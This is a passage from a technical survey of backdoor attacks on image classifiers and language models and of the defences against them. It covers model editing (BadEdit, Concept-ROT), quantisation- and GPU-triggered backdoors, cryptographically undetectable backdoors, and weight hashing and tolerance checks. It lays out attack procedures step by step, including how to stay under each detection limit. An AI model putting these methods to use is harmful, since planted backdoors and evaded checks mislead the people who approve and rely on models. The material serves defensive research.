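The edits above require an attacker to study the model's weights first. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that a fixed script can carry out on any network of a given architecture, whatever its weights. The attacker trains a tiny separate network, usually one channel wide (a channel is the output of one filter), to output 0 on ordinary pictures and a large number, such as 20, on pictures with the trigger. The script then overwrites a one-channel strip of the victim network with this small network, sets all the weights between the strip and the rest of the victim to zero so that the two don't interfere, and connects the strip's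 output to the target class.

The new strip makes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, but the full edit is larger because the attacker also has to write the zeros. In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the attack replaces one of the 262,144 filter grids and zeros out 1,022 more, which is about 0.4% of the layer. The long runs of exact zeros would also be easy to spot in most trained networks, even without a reference model.

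Qi and colleagues attacked each kind of network ten times and reported the median:

| Network | Dataset | Attack success | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
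| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.56 |

Width matters again, for a simpler reason. Losing one channel out of 512 lowers accuracy only slightly, but MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, has few spare channels. An accuracy test would catch the attack in MobileNet-V2 and probably miss it in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

The trigger also worked as a physical object in photographs, at various distances and angles and through a beer glass. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning did not stop the attack. STRIP, a defence that examines inputs while the model runs, had some success against simple patches, but Qi and colleagues thought its overhead and the lost accuracy might be intolerable.

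They also delivered the edit without changing the stored file, using malicious software that intercepted the program's request to read the weights and passed it an altered version.

### Editing what a language model knows

Language models have a different weak point. Each of their layers contains a feed-forward part, in which one matrix produces a list of activations *k* (the key) and a second matrix *W* turns it into an output *v* = *Wk* (the value). Researchers who study model editing treat this as a kind of memory. The key for "the CEO of Apple" retrieves a value that makes the model say "Tim Cook". To replace the stored answer with a new value *v\**, the simplest edit is

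W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v\**. For any other key *q*, the output changes by (v\* − Wk) × (q·k)/(k·k). If *q* is unrelated to *k* and both have *n* entries of similar size, that fraction is about 1/√n, so the width argument applies here too. The edit changes nearly every weight by a small amount, which fully changes the output for *k* but barely changes it for unrelated keys.

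Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used this to plant backdoors. (They are a different group from the one behind OneFlip.) Their trigger was "tq", a rare string that can appear anywhere in a prompt. The key it produces depends on the surrounding words, so they derived keys from 15 examples instead of one. They used a summary of the keys the model produces on ordinary text to steer the edit away from directions that text commonly uses. They also spread the change over three neighbouring layers.

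The researchers tested two models that were already old, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. The edit changed about 31 million weights (2%) in GPT-2 XL and 200 million (3%) in GPT-J, and took two minutes and about six minutes, respectively. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify text as positive or negative, the trigger always produced the attacker's answer. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on inputs without the trigger went from 92.66% to 92.55%, and its score on unrelated reading questions went from 55.6% to 55.5%. The researchers also report accuracy without worked examples, but GPT-2 XL scored only 58% on this two-way choice in that setting, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

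Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data did much worse with the same 15 examples. The attack on GPT-2 XL succeeded 74% of the time, and the model's score on the reading questions fell 11 points. With 67,349 examples, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the score fell about 13 points.

The backdoor also survived retraining. After the researchers fine-tuned the edited GPT-2 XL on the whole clean training set, the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time on two classification tasks. In GPT-J, it worked 89% and 85% of the time.

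*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trigger word with a subject, such as computer science. Instead of the key for one string, it used a direction in the model's activations that texts about the subject share. When a prompt touched on the subject, the edited model answered harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A filter that searches for odd strings would miss this, because the prompt contains none. Harmless questions about computer science presumably still get normal answers, so a test made up of them may not reveal the edit. However, an auditor who has the original matrix would find this type of edit unusually regular.

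| Attack | Model and task | What changes | Attack success | Points of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, limit 0.005 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Potentially every weight, 5.7% by norm | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| Handcrafted backdoor | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Weights around 3% to 10% of the neurons in the final layers | 96% to 100% | 1 |
| Strip replacement | VGG-16, ImageNet | About 0.4% of each 512-channel layer | 99.9% | 1.3 |
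| BadEdit | GPT-J, SST-2 | 200 million of 6 billion weights | 100% | 0.1 |

### Detectors since 2022

Defenders have had time to respond to these attacks, which date from 2020 to 2024. The largest organised effort was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model.

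Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the defender had a reference set of other models to learn from. In large models, the backdoor's traces became too faint to find. Trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse uses, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

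The programme built most of its test models by training on poisoned data, so its results apply more to that kind of backdoor than to handcrafted ones. Hong and colleagues had expected no general solution. They compared the problem to finding hidden malicious code in a compiled program, where a defender can find any known trick but can never rule out a new one. They recommended that whoever trains a model prove how they did it.

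Newer methods sometimes detect tampering without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with an anchor, a second model fine-tuned to match the suspect's activations. In tests on two Llama-2 models with a backdoor that makes them comply with any request when the prompt ends in a secret string, the method could not recover the string. But the five kinds of prompt it ranked as most suspicious included requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which made the tampering obvious. These backdoors came from poisoned training data, and it is not clear how well the method would find an edit as narrow as BadEdit's.

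### Why ordinary tests cannot settle it

An accuracy test can catch a clumsy edit, such as strip replacement in MobileNet-V2, because it measures the edit's side effects, but it can't show that a backdoor is absent. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, and a single wrong answer would look like any other mistake. Random search has almost no chance of finding a trigger made of eight arbitrary tokens, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁰ such strings.

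Testers can look for triggers more cleverly than that, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test always works, given standard assumptions from cryptography. They used digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Their attacker adds a small signature checker to a classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants.

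For example, a dishonest firm that trains a loan classifier for a bank could sell customers a slightly altered application, with a signature hidden in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank can run any number of applications through both the original and the altered classifier, but no efficient method will find even one on which they disagree, because finding one would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

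This guarantee covers testing from the outside. Anyone who reads the network's code could see that it contains a checker, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Reese and colleagues consider added components like this relatively easy to discover, because a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction withstands inspection of the weights too, but only for a simple kind of network. The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and each of its neurons computes

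cos(2π(g·x + b))

where *x* is the input, *g* a list of random weights and *b* a random shift. A dishonest trainer draws the lists *g* so that each one, multiplied by a secret vector *s*, gives almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then moves every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, which reverses the network's yes-or-no answer. Without *s*, these lists look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving lattice problems, on which some newer encryption methods rely. The trainer can follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and cheat only in the random numbers. However, anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can work out *s* and use the backdoor themselves.

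Retraining isn't a sure remedy either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but can't be changed by gradient descent, because changing any single weight doesn't affect its output.

Backdoors that enter through poisoned labels are easier to uncover in principle. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples can't cryptographically hide the rule that defines the trigger. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed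 at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be available only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as in BadEdit and the handcrafted backdoors.

None of these theorems is about small edits. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work, the attacker trains or rebuilds the model and delivers it to a customer who has no approved copy. With an approved copy, the customer would find the signature checker by comparing the two networks. A customer who had chosen the random numbers would see that the first layer did not match them. The proofs also give no figure for how close a backdoored model can be to an approved one, so they can't be used to set a safe tolerance.

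## Models prepared so that rounding changes their behaviour

A tolerance check relies on two copies of a model behaving alike if they differ only by rounding. This is mostly true of ordinary trained models, apart from near-ties like those that led language models to produce different tokens on different GPUs, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Someone can train or edit a model so that it behaves well under one kind of rounding and badly under another.

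### Weights that misbehave after quantisation

Quantisation rounds a range of weights to the same stored value. With a step of 0.004, every weight between 0.010 and 0.014 becomes 0.012. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantised model. The full-precision model can change a lot, because small shifts in many weights add up.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that image classifiers can hide sabotage, targeted errors and backdoors that become active only after quantisation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did the same with language models in three steps:

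1. Fine-tune a public model to misbehave, and check that its quantised version misbehaves too.
2. For each weight, work out the interval of values that round to the same stored value.
3. Fine-tune the full-precision model to behave well again. After each training step, move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge.

The third and last step uses Garg and colleagues' capped training, with the rounding interval as the cap. The scale of each block of weights depends on its largest weight, so the attacker leaves that weight alone. The finished model then always quantises to the malicious one from step 1. To cover several formats at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of the formats' intervals. For a model with one billion weights, step 3 took 84 minutes, compared with 66 for the same training without caps. The uncapped training also removed the bad behaviour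 from the quantised version.

This attack needs a simple rounding rule. The popular GGUF files use a more complicated one, which searches for the scale and offset that best fit each small block, so the rounding of one weight depends on its neighbours and the attacker can't compute exact intervals. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) approximated these intervals by letting each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value, because a weight that moves closer to its rounded value will probably still round there. They also froze the weights that determine the scales, roughly a fifth of the total. About 80% of the weights kept their stored values, which was enough for the attack to work.

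The GGUF rows below come from *Mind the Gap* and the others from the 2024 paper. The percentages show how often each model misbehaved.

| Model | Format | Behaviour | Original model | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | 8-bit | Writes insecure code | 29.5% | 17.4% | 97.2% |
| Phi-2 | 8-bit | Writes insecure code | 21.8% | 2.0% | 81.5% |
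| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Writes insecure code | 28.5% | 0.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-2b | 4-bit | Refuses harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2b | 4-bit | Mentions McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GGUF | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit GGUF | Complies with harmful requests | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

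In full precision, the prepared coding models wrote safer code than the originals, which would make people more likely to choose them. General tests reveal little of the change. The Llama model prepared to write insecure code scored 65.7% on MMLU in full precision and 64.6% in 4 bits. An attacker can also target nine GGUF formats with one file, but the attack is then weaker. In the same 4-bit format, 64% of the code was insecure instead of 80%.

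Comparing weights reveals nothing wrong with these models, because an honest conversion produced the quantised weights, which differ from the approved ones only by ordinary rounding. If a checker repeats the conversion, the hashes will match unless running it on a different machine introduces small differences.

### Who could do this, and how reliably

The attacker needs a public model, some training data and enough computing power to fine-tune the model, but no access to the victim's machine. Anyone who can upload a model can try the attack, and *AGENTQ* (2026) notes that common software lets users quantise a model by changing one setting. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* reports a version of the attack that survives further fine-tuning by the user.

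The attacker has to guess which format the victim will use, unless they are an insider at the vendor who knows it. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prepared two translation models to swap friend and foe when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. Neither model swapped any terms in 16-bit floating point, but after quantisation they swapped up to 85% of them. When the researchers prepared the models for 8 bits but quantised them to NF4, a 4-bit format, the rate fell from 84% to 46% for one model and from 86% to 5% for the other.

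The preparation also lowered the model's full-precision translation quality by five to six points on a 100-point measure, a drop that a strict acceptance test could catch. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

### Defences that disturb the rounding

One simple defence is to add random noise to every weight before quantising. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the Phi-2 model from the table. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the 8-bit version wrote secure code 97.5% of the time instead of 18.5%, and its score on a coding test rose slightly. Noise ten times smaller raised the rate only to 32.6%, and noise ten times larger ruined the model's coding ability.

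Adding noise probably works because the attack depends on keeping weights inside narrow intervals. In an 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the average interval is about 0.0007 wide, so noise of 0.001 pushes many weights into a neighbouring one. The right amount of noise differs between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Mind the Gap* found that 0.0001 was enough and that 0.001 did noticeable harm. To find the right amount, a defender has to measure the bad behaviour, which requires knowing what it is.

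*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defences on four small language models. Noise of 0.001 kept the average success rate across formats to at most 11% for each of three attacks that use rounding intervals, including the one in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026).

Noise did not stop a newer attack, *Widening the Gap*, which inserts a few very large weights that stretch the scale so far that other weights round to zero. For example, if the largest weight in an 8-bit block is 0.5, the step is about 0.004. Adding a weight of 50 raises the step to about 0.4, so every weight with a magnitude below about 0.2 rounds to zero. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 59% with noise and 66% to 69% with two other existing defences.

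Seo and colleagues' own method reduced this to 0.3%. It runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts and also passes each layer's input through the full-precision version of that layer. It then stores a correction that restores the full-precision result in the directions where the two outputs differ. The correction raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes. With a smaller correction, memory use was 2.9 gigabytes and the success rate was 7%.

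The researchers didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and keeps the difference small on harmless prompts. Like noise, the correction changes the model that the customer runs, so someone has to approve the result again.

### Same weights, different GPUs

Quantisation produces a second set of weights that somebody could test. But in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers that give different answers to the same picture on different GPUs, with the same weights. They exploited tiny numerical differences between the GPUs. In one example, a sum that should be exactly 1 came to 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

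In ordinary models, differences this small rarely change a prediction. Dong and colleagues had prepared a model in which one flipped bit was enough to misclassify a chosen picture. Möller and colleagues used a similar idea, with rounding differences in place of the flipped bit:

1. Train the model until its two highest scores for the chosen picture are almost tied. Penalise changes to the weights so that other answers stay the same.
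2. Make 256 slightly different copies. Half have their weights rearranged, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but adds the numbers in a different order. The other half have five flipped bits each.
3. Run every copy on both GPUs and look for one where they disagree. If there is none, repeat from step 1.

Möller and colleagues tested three classifiers on ImageNet pictures, using five GPU set-ups. The prepared models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In float32, success rates averaged between 94% and 100% for each combination of model and GPU, excluding one pair of set-ups that gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18. In float16 and bfloat16, the averages were above 99%. Higher precision therefore offers little protection, even though unprepared language models gave steady scores in float32 in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

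The attack can also target one type of GPU and leave the others unaffected, with success rates of 64% to 99%. An engineer investigating a complaint on a development machine with a different type of GPU could then see the right answer every time.

The attack works only on pictures the attacker has chosen in advance, and its success rate falls as the number of pictures grows. The rate was still above 50% with four pictures, but the attack was ineffective with larger sets. The attacker also has to supply the model, know which GPUs the customer uses and have access to the same types.

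Möller and colleagues tried four countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the input | Little effect up to about 1,000 units in the last place, then success falls quickly |
| Change the batch size | Success stays near 100%, falls to about 50% or 20%, or drops to almost zero, depending on the model and the GPUs |
| Run a float32 model partly in 16 bits | 10% to 25% of the backdoors still work |
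| Fine-tune for one step on clean data | At most 6% still work |

A unit in the last place is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. For a float32 pixel value between 0.5 and 1, a thousand of these units is about 0.00006. One brightness step in an 8-bit picture is about 0.004, so a defender can add noise well above the threshold without visibly changing the picture. But the test measured only whether the two GPUs agreed. The chosen picture is still very close to the boundary between two classes, so both GPUs may now agree on the wrong class.

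A check that compares scores within a tolerance will pass here, because the scores differ only by normal rounding. The checker could treat an answer as undecided when its top two scores differ by less than the tolerance. That would also flag ordinary near-ties, and it would flag the chosen picture only if the checker happened to test that picture.

### Networks that detect how they are run

An attacker can also make a model react to the arithmetic on every input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, did this with a single added neuron that computes

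16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

From 16,777,216 upwards, neighbouring float32 numbers are at least 2 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the neuron outputs 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, it outputs 1. A few more neurons turn this into a switch that moves every class score along by one place, which makes correct answers wrong. The researchers added it to a network that reads handwritten digits, a task on which random guessing would score about 10%. With the switch set to act in 32 bits, the network scored 0.11% in 32 bits and 98.11% in 64 bits. With the opposite setting, the scores were reversed.

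Other versions use longer sums of the same kind to detect the order of additions. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on one GPU, scored 0.11% when it handled pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten. A harder version stayed dormant in all eight environments the researchers tried.

They also ran ten set-ups of verification software, which is meant to prove that small changes to an input can't change the answer. Every set-up missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch, and wrongly classified 94 to 97 of 100 test pictures as safe. These programs assume exact arithmetic or one order of additions, while the deployed network may add in a different order.

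Anyone who can edit the weights and add a few neurons could build such a network. The attack as described is easy to detect because it needs weights in the millions and misclassifies every picture in an environment that triggers it. Szász and colleagues say their aim was theoretical, but they suggest making the attack harder to detect by spreading the large weights over several layers and having it act only when a certain pixel is bright enough.

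In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) made a digit classifier more sensitive to rounding without adding a switch. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it with the biases of the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so each neuron's original value loses most of its digits before the million is subtracted. The rounding error in the scores grew about a millionfold, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

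A formally verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures as safe from small changes. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same edit to a network trained on small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates. Searches at the same distances found no false certificates for the original networks. Murray's remedy is a certifier that also bounds the rounding error. This certifier is sound but certifies fewer inputs.

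This edit would also make a tolerance far too wide if somebody set it by measuring how much runs of the prepared model disagree, because the disagreement could be up to a million times larger than normal. Measuring on models without the edit would avoid this.

### A reference model that already has the fault

All of these models can pass a comparison with the reference model, because the reference model is the prepared one. A match proves that the customer is running the approved model, but not that the model behaves the same way in the customer's format, on their GPUs and with their batch sizes as it did when it was approved.

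An approver can close part of this gap by testing the model as the customer will run it and using the exact quantised weights as the reference. Dardini and colleagues recommend certifying the final deployed configuration for this reason. Such tests would expose most of the quantised language models above, because those models misbehave in a large share of their answers. They would also expose Szász and colleagues' switch in any environment that sets it off. However, every new format, GPU type or batch size needs its own round of tests.

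Testing the deployed version is much less effective when the behaviour also needs a particular input, as with the pictures Möller and colleagues chose or a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation. The approver then needs something like the proof of training that Hong and colleagues recommended for handcrafted backdoors.

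## Comparing stored weights

When a customer should have an exact copy of the approved weights file, comparing the hashes of the two files is enough. This check needs no threshold, so it can catch an edit of any size.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used hashes to check copies of the weights while training a language model on computers scattered around the world. Each worker downloaded the latest weights in pieces, joined them, and compared the hash of the result with one from the training machines. If the hashes differed, the worker discarded the copy and tried the next version. Yao and colleagues fix the weights with hashes that also cover each matrix's shape and number format.

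The hashes have to cover every file. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that look up some of their information in a separate memory table. The attack changes only the weights that blend the table's output into the rest of the model, so a hash of the table would still match. A check against a signed list of hashes for all the files accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six matrices that the attack had changed.

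An exact check is no use when honest work produces different bytes. This can happen when two people convert the same model to a smaller format on different machines. It also happens when someone repeats the training to recompute the weights, because each training step builds on the rounding errors of earlier steps.

### Rechecking a copy while it serves

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses that hash in the signed record of every later answer. If a bit flips in memory after startup, the records will still contain the approved hash. Catching the flip requires hashing the weights in memory again.

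GPUs can hash a model's weights quickly. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a program that hashes a model directly in GPU memory. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, and a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. Across several models and hash functions, the GPU was 11 to 269 times faster, so the best case for GPT2-XL is probably about a tenth of a second. The program needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory and gave identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU.

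Gan and Ghodsi built the program to catch tampering before the weights reach the GPU, but an operator could also rerun it every minute. It can hash each layer separately, which helps a customer who has fine-tuned only a few layers, because the others should still match the approved model exactly. However, the program runs on the same GPU as the model, so an attacker who controls the page tables could direct it to a clean copy of the weights.

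Rechecking every minute still lets the model use altered weights for up to a minute. Even checking at every use leaves a short gap. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing a language-model server's cached activations each time the server reuses them for another request. The hash covers a copy in main memory, so a bit that flips on the GPU just after the copying goes unnoticed until the next reuse.

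Checking the weights as the chip reads them closes this gap. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version for 8-bit classifiers. It splits the weights into groups and adds up the codes in each group, using secret plus and minus signs. It keeps two bits of each total in memory on the chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them. As the model runs, the chip repeats the sums and compares the results with the stored bits. On ResNet-18, this caught an average of 9.6 out of every 10 flips from progressive bit search. In simulation, it added less than 1% to the running time.

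The two bits record how many whole 128s fit into the total, modulo 4. Flipping the top bit of a weight moves the total by 128, so a single top-bit flip in a group always changes the two bits. A flip worth 64 steps changes them only half the time, and moving a weight by one step changes them about 1 time in 128. The scheme therefore suits detecting attacks that make accuracy collapse, but it would miss most small edits.

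Newer hardware designs also cover small edits. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides short codes in the lowest bits of 4-bit weights. The codes depend on a secret key and on the weights, and every stored bit affects a final 128-bit tag. The chip may start computing after a few quick checks, but it releases no result until the tag matches. In tests, reading all the weights of a small Qwen model took 0.41% longer. Perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average. Because the codes change the weights, somebody has to approve the file that contains them. The check also requires a chip that supports it.

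*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden codes to repair weights as well as check them. After the SilentStriker attack reduced an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 70% to 37% on MMLU, the repair brought it back to 70%. For language models, the scheme leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations, and the output matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. *TFL* made most of its flips in the output matrix.

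Operators can also recheck a few layers at a time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, pick *k* of a model's *M* layers at random after every 50 to 500 tokens. If an attacker has altered *t* layers, the chance of escaping *r* rounds is

[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the model has 32 layers, one of them altered, and each round checks four. A round misses the altered layer 87.5% of the time, but the chance of missing it 35 times in a row is under 1%. With a round every 50 tokens, that takes 1,750 tokens, or a few pages of text.

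The formula assumes that rechecking an altered layer always exposes the change. Zhang and colleagues check a watermark that a device maker puts in the layer's activations to tell its own model from somebody else's. A small edit might leave the watermark readable and so go undetected. Hashing the sampled layers instead would make the formula hold.

### Four measures and two edits

A checker who can't expect identical bytes has to measure the difference and decide how much to allow. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard that includes such a check. For each layer, whoever quantises a model would publish the largest error in any weight and the mean squared error, which is the squared Euclidean norm of the difference divided by the number of weights. Users would reject files whose errors exceed the limit for their format.

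The draft doesn't suggest any limits, and the numbers in its example can't both be right. If the largest error is 0.0012, the mean squared error can't be more than 0.0012², or about 0.0000014, but the example gives 0.00003.

The choice of measure matters even with sensible limits. For example, a matrix of 1,048,576 weights (1,024 rows of 1,024) with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 has a norm of 0.1 × √1,048,576 = 102.4. Edit A changes one weight from 0.375 to 1.5, as OneFlip can by flipping a single bit. Edit B changes every weight by 0.005.

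The limits on the largest change and on the share of weights that changed a lot are just above the largest differences that Liu and Tsai (2026) found between untampered 4-bit files in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. The other two limits are round numbers.

| Measure | Limit | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.24 | 1.125, fails | 0.005, passes |
| Share of weights moved by over 0.1 standard deviations (0.01) | 0.2% | 0.0001%, passes | 0%, passes |
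| Relative Euclidean norm | 2% | 1.1%, passes | 5%, fails |
| Number of weights touched | 10,486 (1%) | 1, passes | 1,048,576, fails |

Only the check on the largest change catches edit A. The checks on the norm and the number of weights changed catch edit B. The check on the share of weights that moved far misses both edits, because A moves too few weights and B doesn't move any of them far enough.

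Even if a checker applies all four limits, an attacker who knows them can stay within them. Suppose the attacker changes only the 1,024 weights that feed one output, moving each by 0.009 in whichever direction raises the output on a chosen input. The largest change is 0.009, no weight moves by more than 0.1 standard deviations, the relative norm is 0.28%, and the edit changes 0.1% of the weights. If the incoming activations are about 1 in size, the output on the chosen input rises by 9.2, compared with a typical output size of about 0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2.

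### Why honest 4-bit files differ

Liu and Tsai studied the effects of converting models to 4-bit GGUF files with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program. The format groups small blocks of weights into superblocks of 256 weights, and the program searches for the best scale for each block.

The search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors compute this in one operation and round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the computer rounds once, but 0.01 if it rounds twice, because the product is first rounded to 5.61. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can decide which one the search picks, and a different scale changes the stored numbers for its whole block.

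Liu and Tsai built the same version of llama.cpp on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. On each machine, they converted the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to four formats. Repeating a conversion ten times on one machine always gave identical bytes. Three of the four formats differed between the two machines. The fourth, an 8-bit format that doesn't search for scales, matched. All the differences were in the weights and none in the descriptive data at the start of the file. In larger models, a larger share of the bytes differed.

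A compiler setting that forbids the single-rounding operation made each of the four formats identical across the two machines. Perplexity, a measure of quality, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The setting was not the default in llama.cpp as of September 2026.

### How much tampering fits under the noise

Without the compiler setting, a checker has to tell honest differences from deliberate ones. In the 4-bit file from the ARM machine, 0.22% of the weights differed from the reference, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored 4-bit code moves the weight by at least one quantisation step. For weights picked at random, the median move was 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times the median honest difference.

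These figures come from comparing two 4-bit files. Comparing a 4-bit file with the full-precision original, as Sharif proposes, is much less sensitive. If a typical step is 0.27 standard deviations, rounding moves the weights by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, so the relative norm is about 8% even for an untampered file. Edit B from the table, at 5%, would barely raise that.

Liu and Tsai measured tampering by the share of weights in each matrix that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They changed a random selection of weights in honest conversions by one step each. They then looked for the detection floor, the smallest share of altered weights at which this measure almost perfectly separated the tampered matrices from the honest ones.

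| Format | Median size of a one-step edit, in standard deviations | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 0.27 | 0.02% of weights |
| 5-bit (Q5_K) | 0.13 | 0.005% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 0.06 | 0.05% |

The 6-bit format has the highest floor because most of its steps are smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, so the measure doesn't count them.

These floors apply when the checker knows which version of llama.cpp the converter used and which two machine set-ups to expect. The weights differed more between other pairs of set-ups. Between the two ARM builds, 0.018% of the 4-bit weights moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. For some pairs involving an x86 machine, 0.13% to 0.19% did, and the detection floor rose to 0.1%.

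A checker who doesn't know where a file came from has to allow for all of these pairs. Liu and Tsai set one limit for the whole model at 0.19%, the highest honest value among five pairs. The limit raised no false alarm on a sixth pair, which involved a file that someone else had published, and it caught every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed. But the 1.5-billion-weight model has 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, so an attacker could make about two million one-step edits at random places without reaching the limit. If the checker knows the pair of set-ups but can't rebuild the file exactly, that number falls to about 200,000.

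Random edits mostly cancel out, so two million of them may have little effect. An attacker can hide edits better by choosing which weights to change. In some blocks the scale is so small that one step moves a weight by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This is true of 0.43% of the 4-bit weights, about 4.7 million, and changing all of them by one step hardly raised the measured share. But these are by definition the smallest edits available, and their total size was only an eighth to a quarter of that of the same number of random edits.

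Counting edits is a poor way to detect a few large ones, so Liu and Tsai also measured the largest change to any weight in the model. Honest 4-bit files differed by at most 2.36 standard deviations in any weight. Moving one randomly chosen weight to the farthest value its 4-bit code allowed produced a difference of 2.40 to 2.52 standard deviations. A limit of 2.36 therefore caught single large edits in all their tests, but only narrowly, and honest files from another model or machine could easily differ by more than that.

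They also tried multiplying the scales by a constant, which moves nearly every weight by a fraction of a step. A 0.5% increase raised perplexity by 0.29% and passed all the measures. A 1% increase raised it by 0.98% and passed the measures for the whole model. A 2% increase ruined the model, and the measures detected it. They don't report trying to aim such a change at particular inputs.

### The edit that no threshold caught

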